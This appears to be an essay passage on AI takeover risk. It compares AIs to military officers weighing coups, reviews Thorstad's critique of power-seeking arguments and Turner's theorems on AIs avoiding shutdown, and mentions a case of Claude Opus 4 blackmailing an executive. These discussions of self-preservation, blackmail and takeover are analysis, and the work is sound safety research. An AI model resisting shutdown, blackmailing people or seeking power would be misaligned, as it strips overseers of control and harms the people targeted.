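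No precedent fits every kind of AI. Coups are the best guide to how an AI would behave if it were a strategic insider whose takeover attempt might fail. The data on coups are also better than the data on other precedents, because researchers have counted failed attempts and years with no attempts. Most lists of historical warnings include only cases that ended badly, so they can't show how often trusting a powerful servant works out well.

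### The case against expecting AIs to seek power

All these comparisons would matter much less if AIs were unlikely to want power. Thorstad argues that leading arguments for expecting them to want it fail to establish a strong enough conclusion. He separates three claims that writers often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
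- Many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Each claim needs more support than the one before. Thorstad could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Wanting to rule the world is even more extreme, and most people find the idea unappealing.

A common argument for the strongest claim is that developers can't specify goals exactly, so AIs will be misaligned. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but thinks it could be harmless. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned without wanting to disempower anybody. He also thinks advanced language models understand human values too well to repeat the crude mistakes of simpler systems. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer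 trying to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up its research.

Alexander Turner and colleagues offered a mathematical argument in 2021. In a simple version, an AI can shut down, or stay on and then choose outcome A or B. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown, A and B, and staying on is best in four of them. If there were 99 outcomes besides shutdown, staying on would be best in 99 percent of the possible assignments. Their theorems extend this reasoning to longer sequences of choices. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that AIs would tend to gather resources at others' expense.

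Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is very different from wanting to disempower humanity. The share of AIs that would avoid shutdown also depends on how developers arrange the options. They could replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the AI could enter but never leave. By the same reasoning, most AIs would go there. Finally, training doesn't choose values at random. A well-brought-up person is unlikely to harm an old lady crossing the road, even though there are many ways to do it.

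These objections are strong against the claim that almost any intelligent AI would seek to rule, but weaker against the claim that some might. GPT-4o's answer shows that it could explain why mass infection is wrong, but doesn't show how it would act if it had the power. Claude Opus 4 could presumably have explained why blackmail is wrong, but it still blackmailed the executive.

Carlsmith's version of the argument, as Thorstad presents it, also requires only that some misaligned systems seek power. Similarly, coups happen even though most officers never attempt one. If each of 100 independently trained AIs had a 1 percent chance of wanting to take over, the chance that at least one did would be 63 percent. That AI would still have to overcome people and the other 99 AIs, so a few power-seeking AIs need not lead to a takeover.

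Thorstad claims to show only that the leading arguments fall short, which leaves open whether their conclusion is true. Coup research can't settle the question because it studies armies, which nearly always contain somebody who would like to replace the ruler. Thorstad doubts whether there will be AIs with a similar desire.

### Why no coup statistic gives the probability of an AI takeover

About 4 percent of country-years have a coup attempt. To turn this into a forecast for AI, we would have to decide what corresponds to a country. If each of five leading companies counts as one, the forecast is 0.2 takeover attempts a year. If each of a million copies of an AI counts as one, it is 40,000 a year. We can't tell from the coup data which to use, and we shouldn't trust either forecast.

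The success rate of coups reflects the opportunities officers had, the odds they accepted and the defences they faced, and all three could be different for an AI. To adjust the rate for AI, we would need to know the AI's goals, its chance of success and its alternatives, and if we knew those, we would no longer need the coup statistic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogical arguments that make a conclusion more probable from those that only show it is worth investigating. We can't get the probability of an AI takeover from coup research, but the research can suggest which features of an AI's situation are worth investigating.

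Ranking those features by their influence requires less similarity between officers and AIs than estimating the probability of a takeover attempt does. Suppose researchers found that officers' decisions depend more on whether they expect to be dismissed than on how severe the punishment would be. The sizes of the two effects would almost certainly be different for an AI, but their order might be the same if the AI compared its options in a similar way. The ranking might not hold for every AI. Punishment matters less as success becomes more certain, and an AI that has not weighed its options may respond to neither factor.

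Developers, unlike coup researchers, can test such a ranking by experiment. They can give copies of an AI the same simulated opportunity while changing only its replacement date, its chance of success or the penalty for failure, and see which change has the largest effect. The results would apply most directly to small temptations in settings the AI believed were real. A world takeover would be a much larger temptation and much harder to simulate convincingly.
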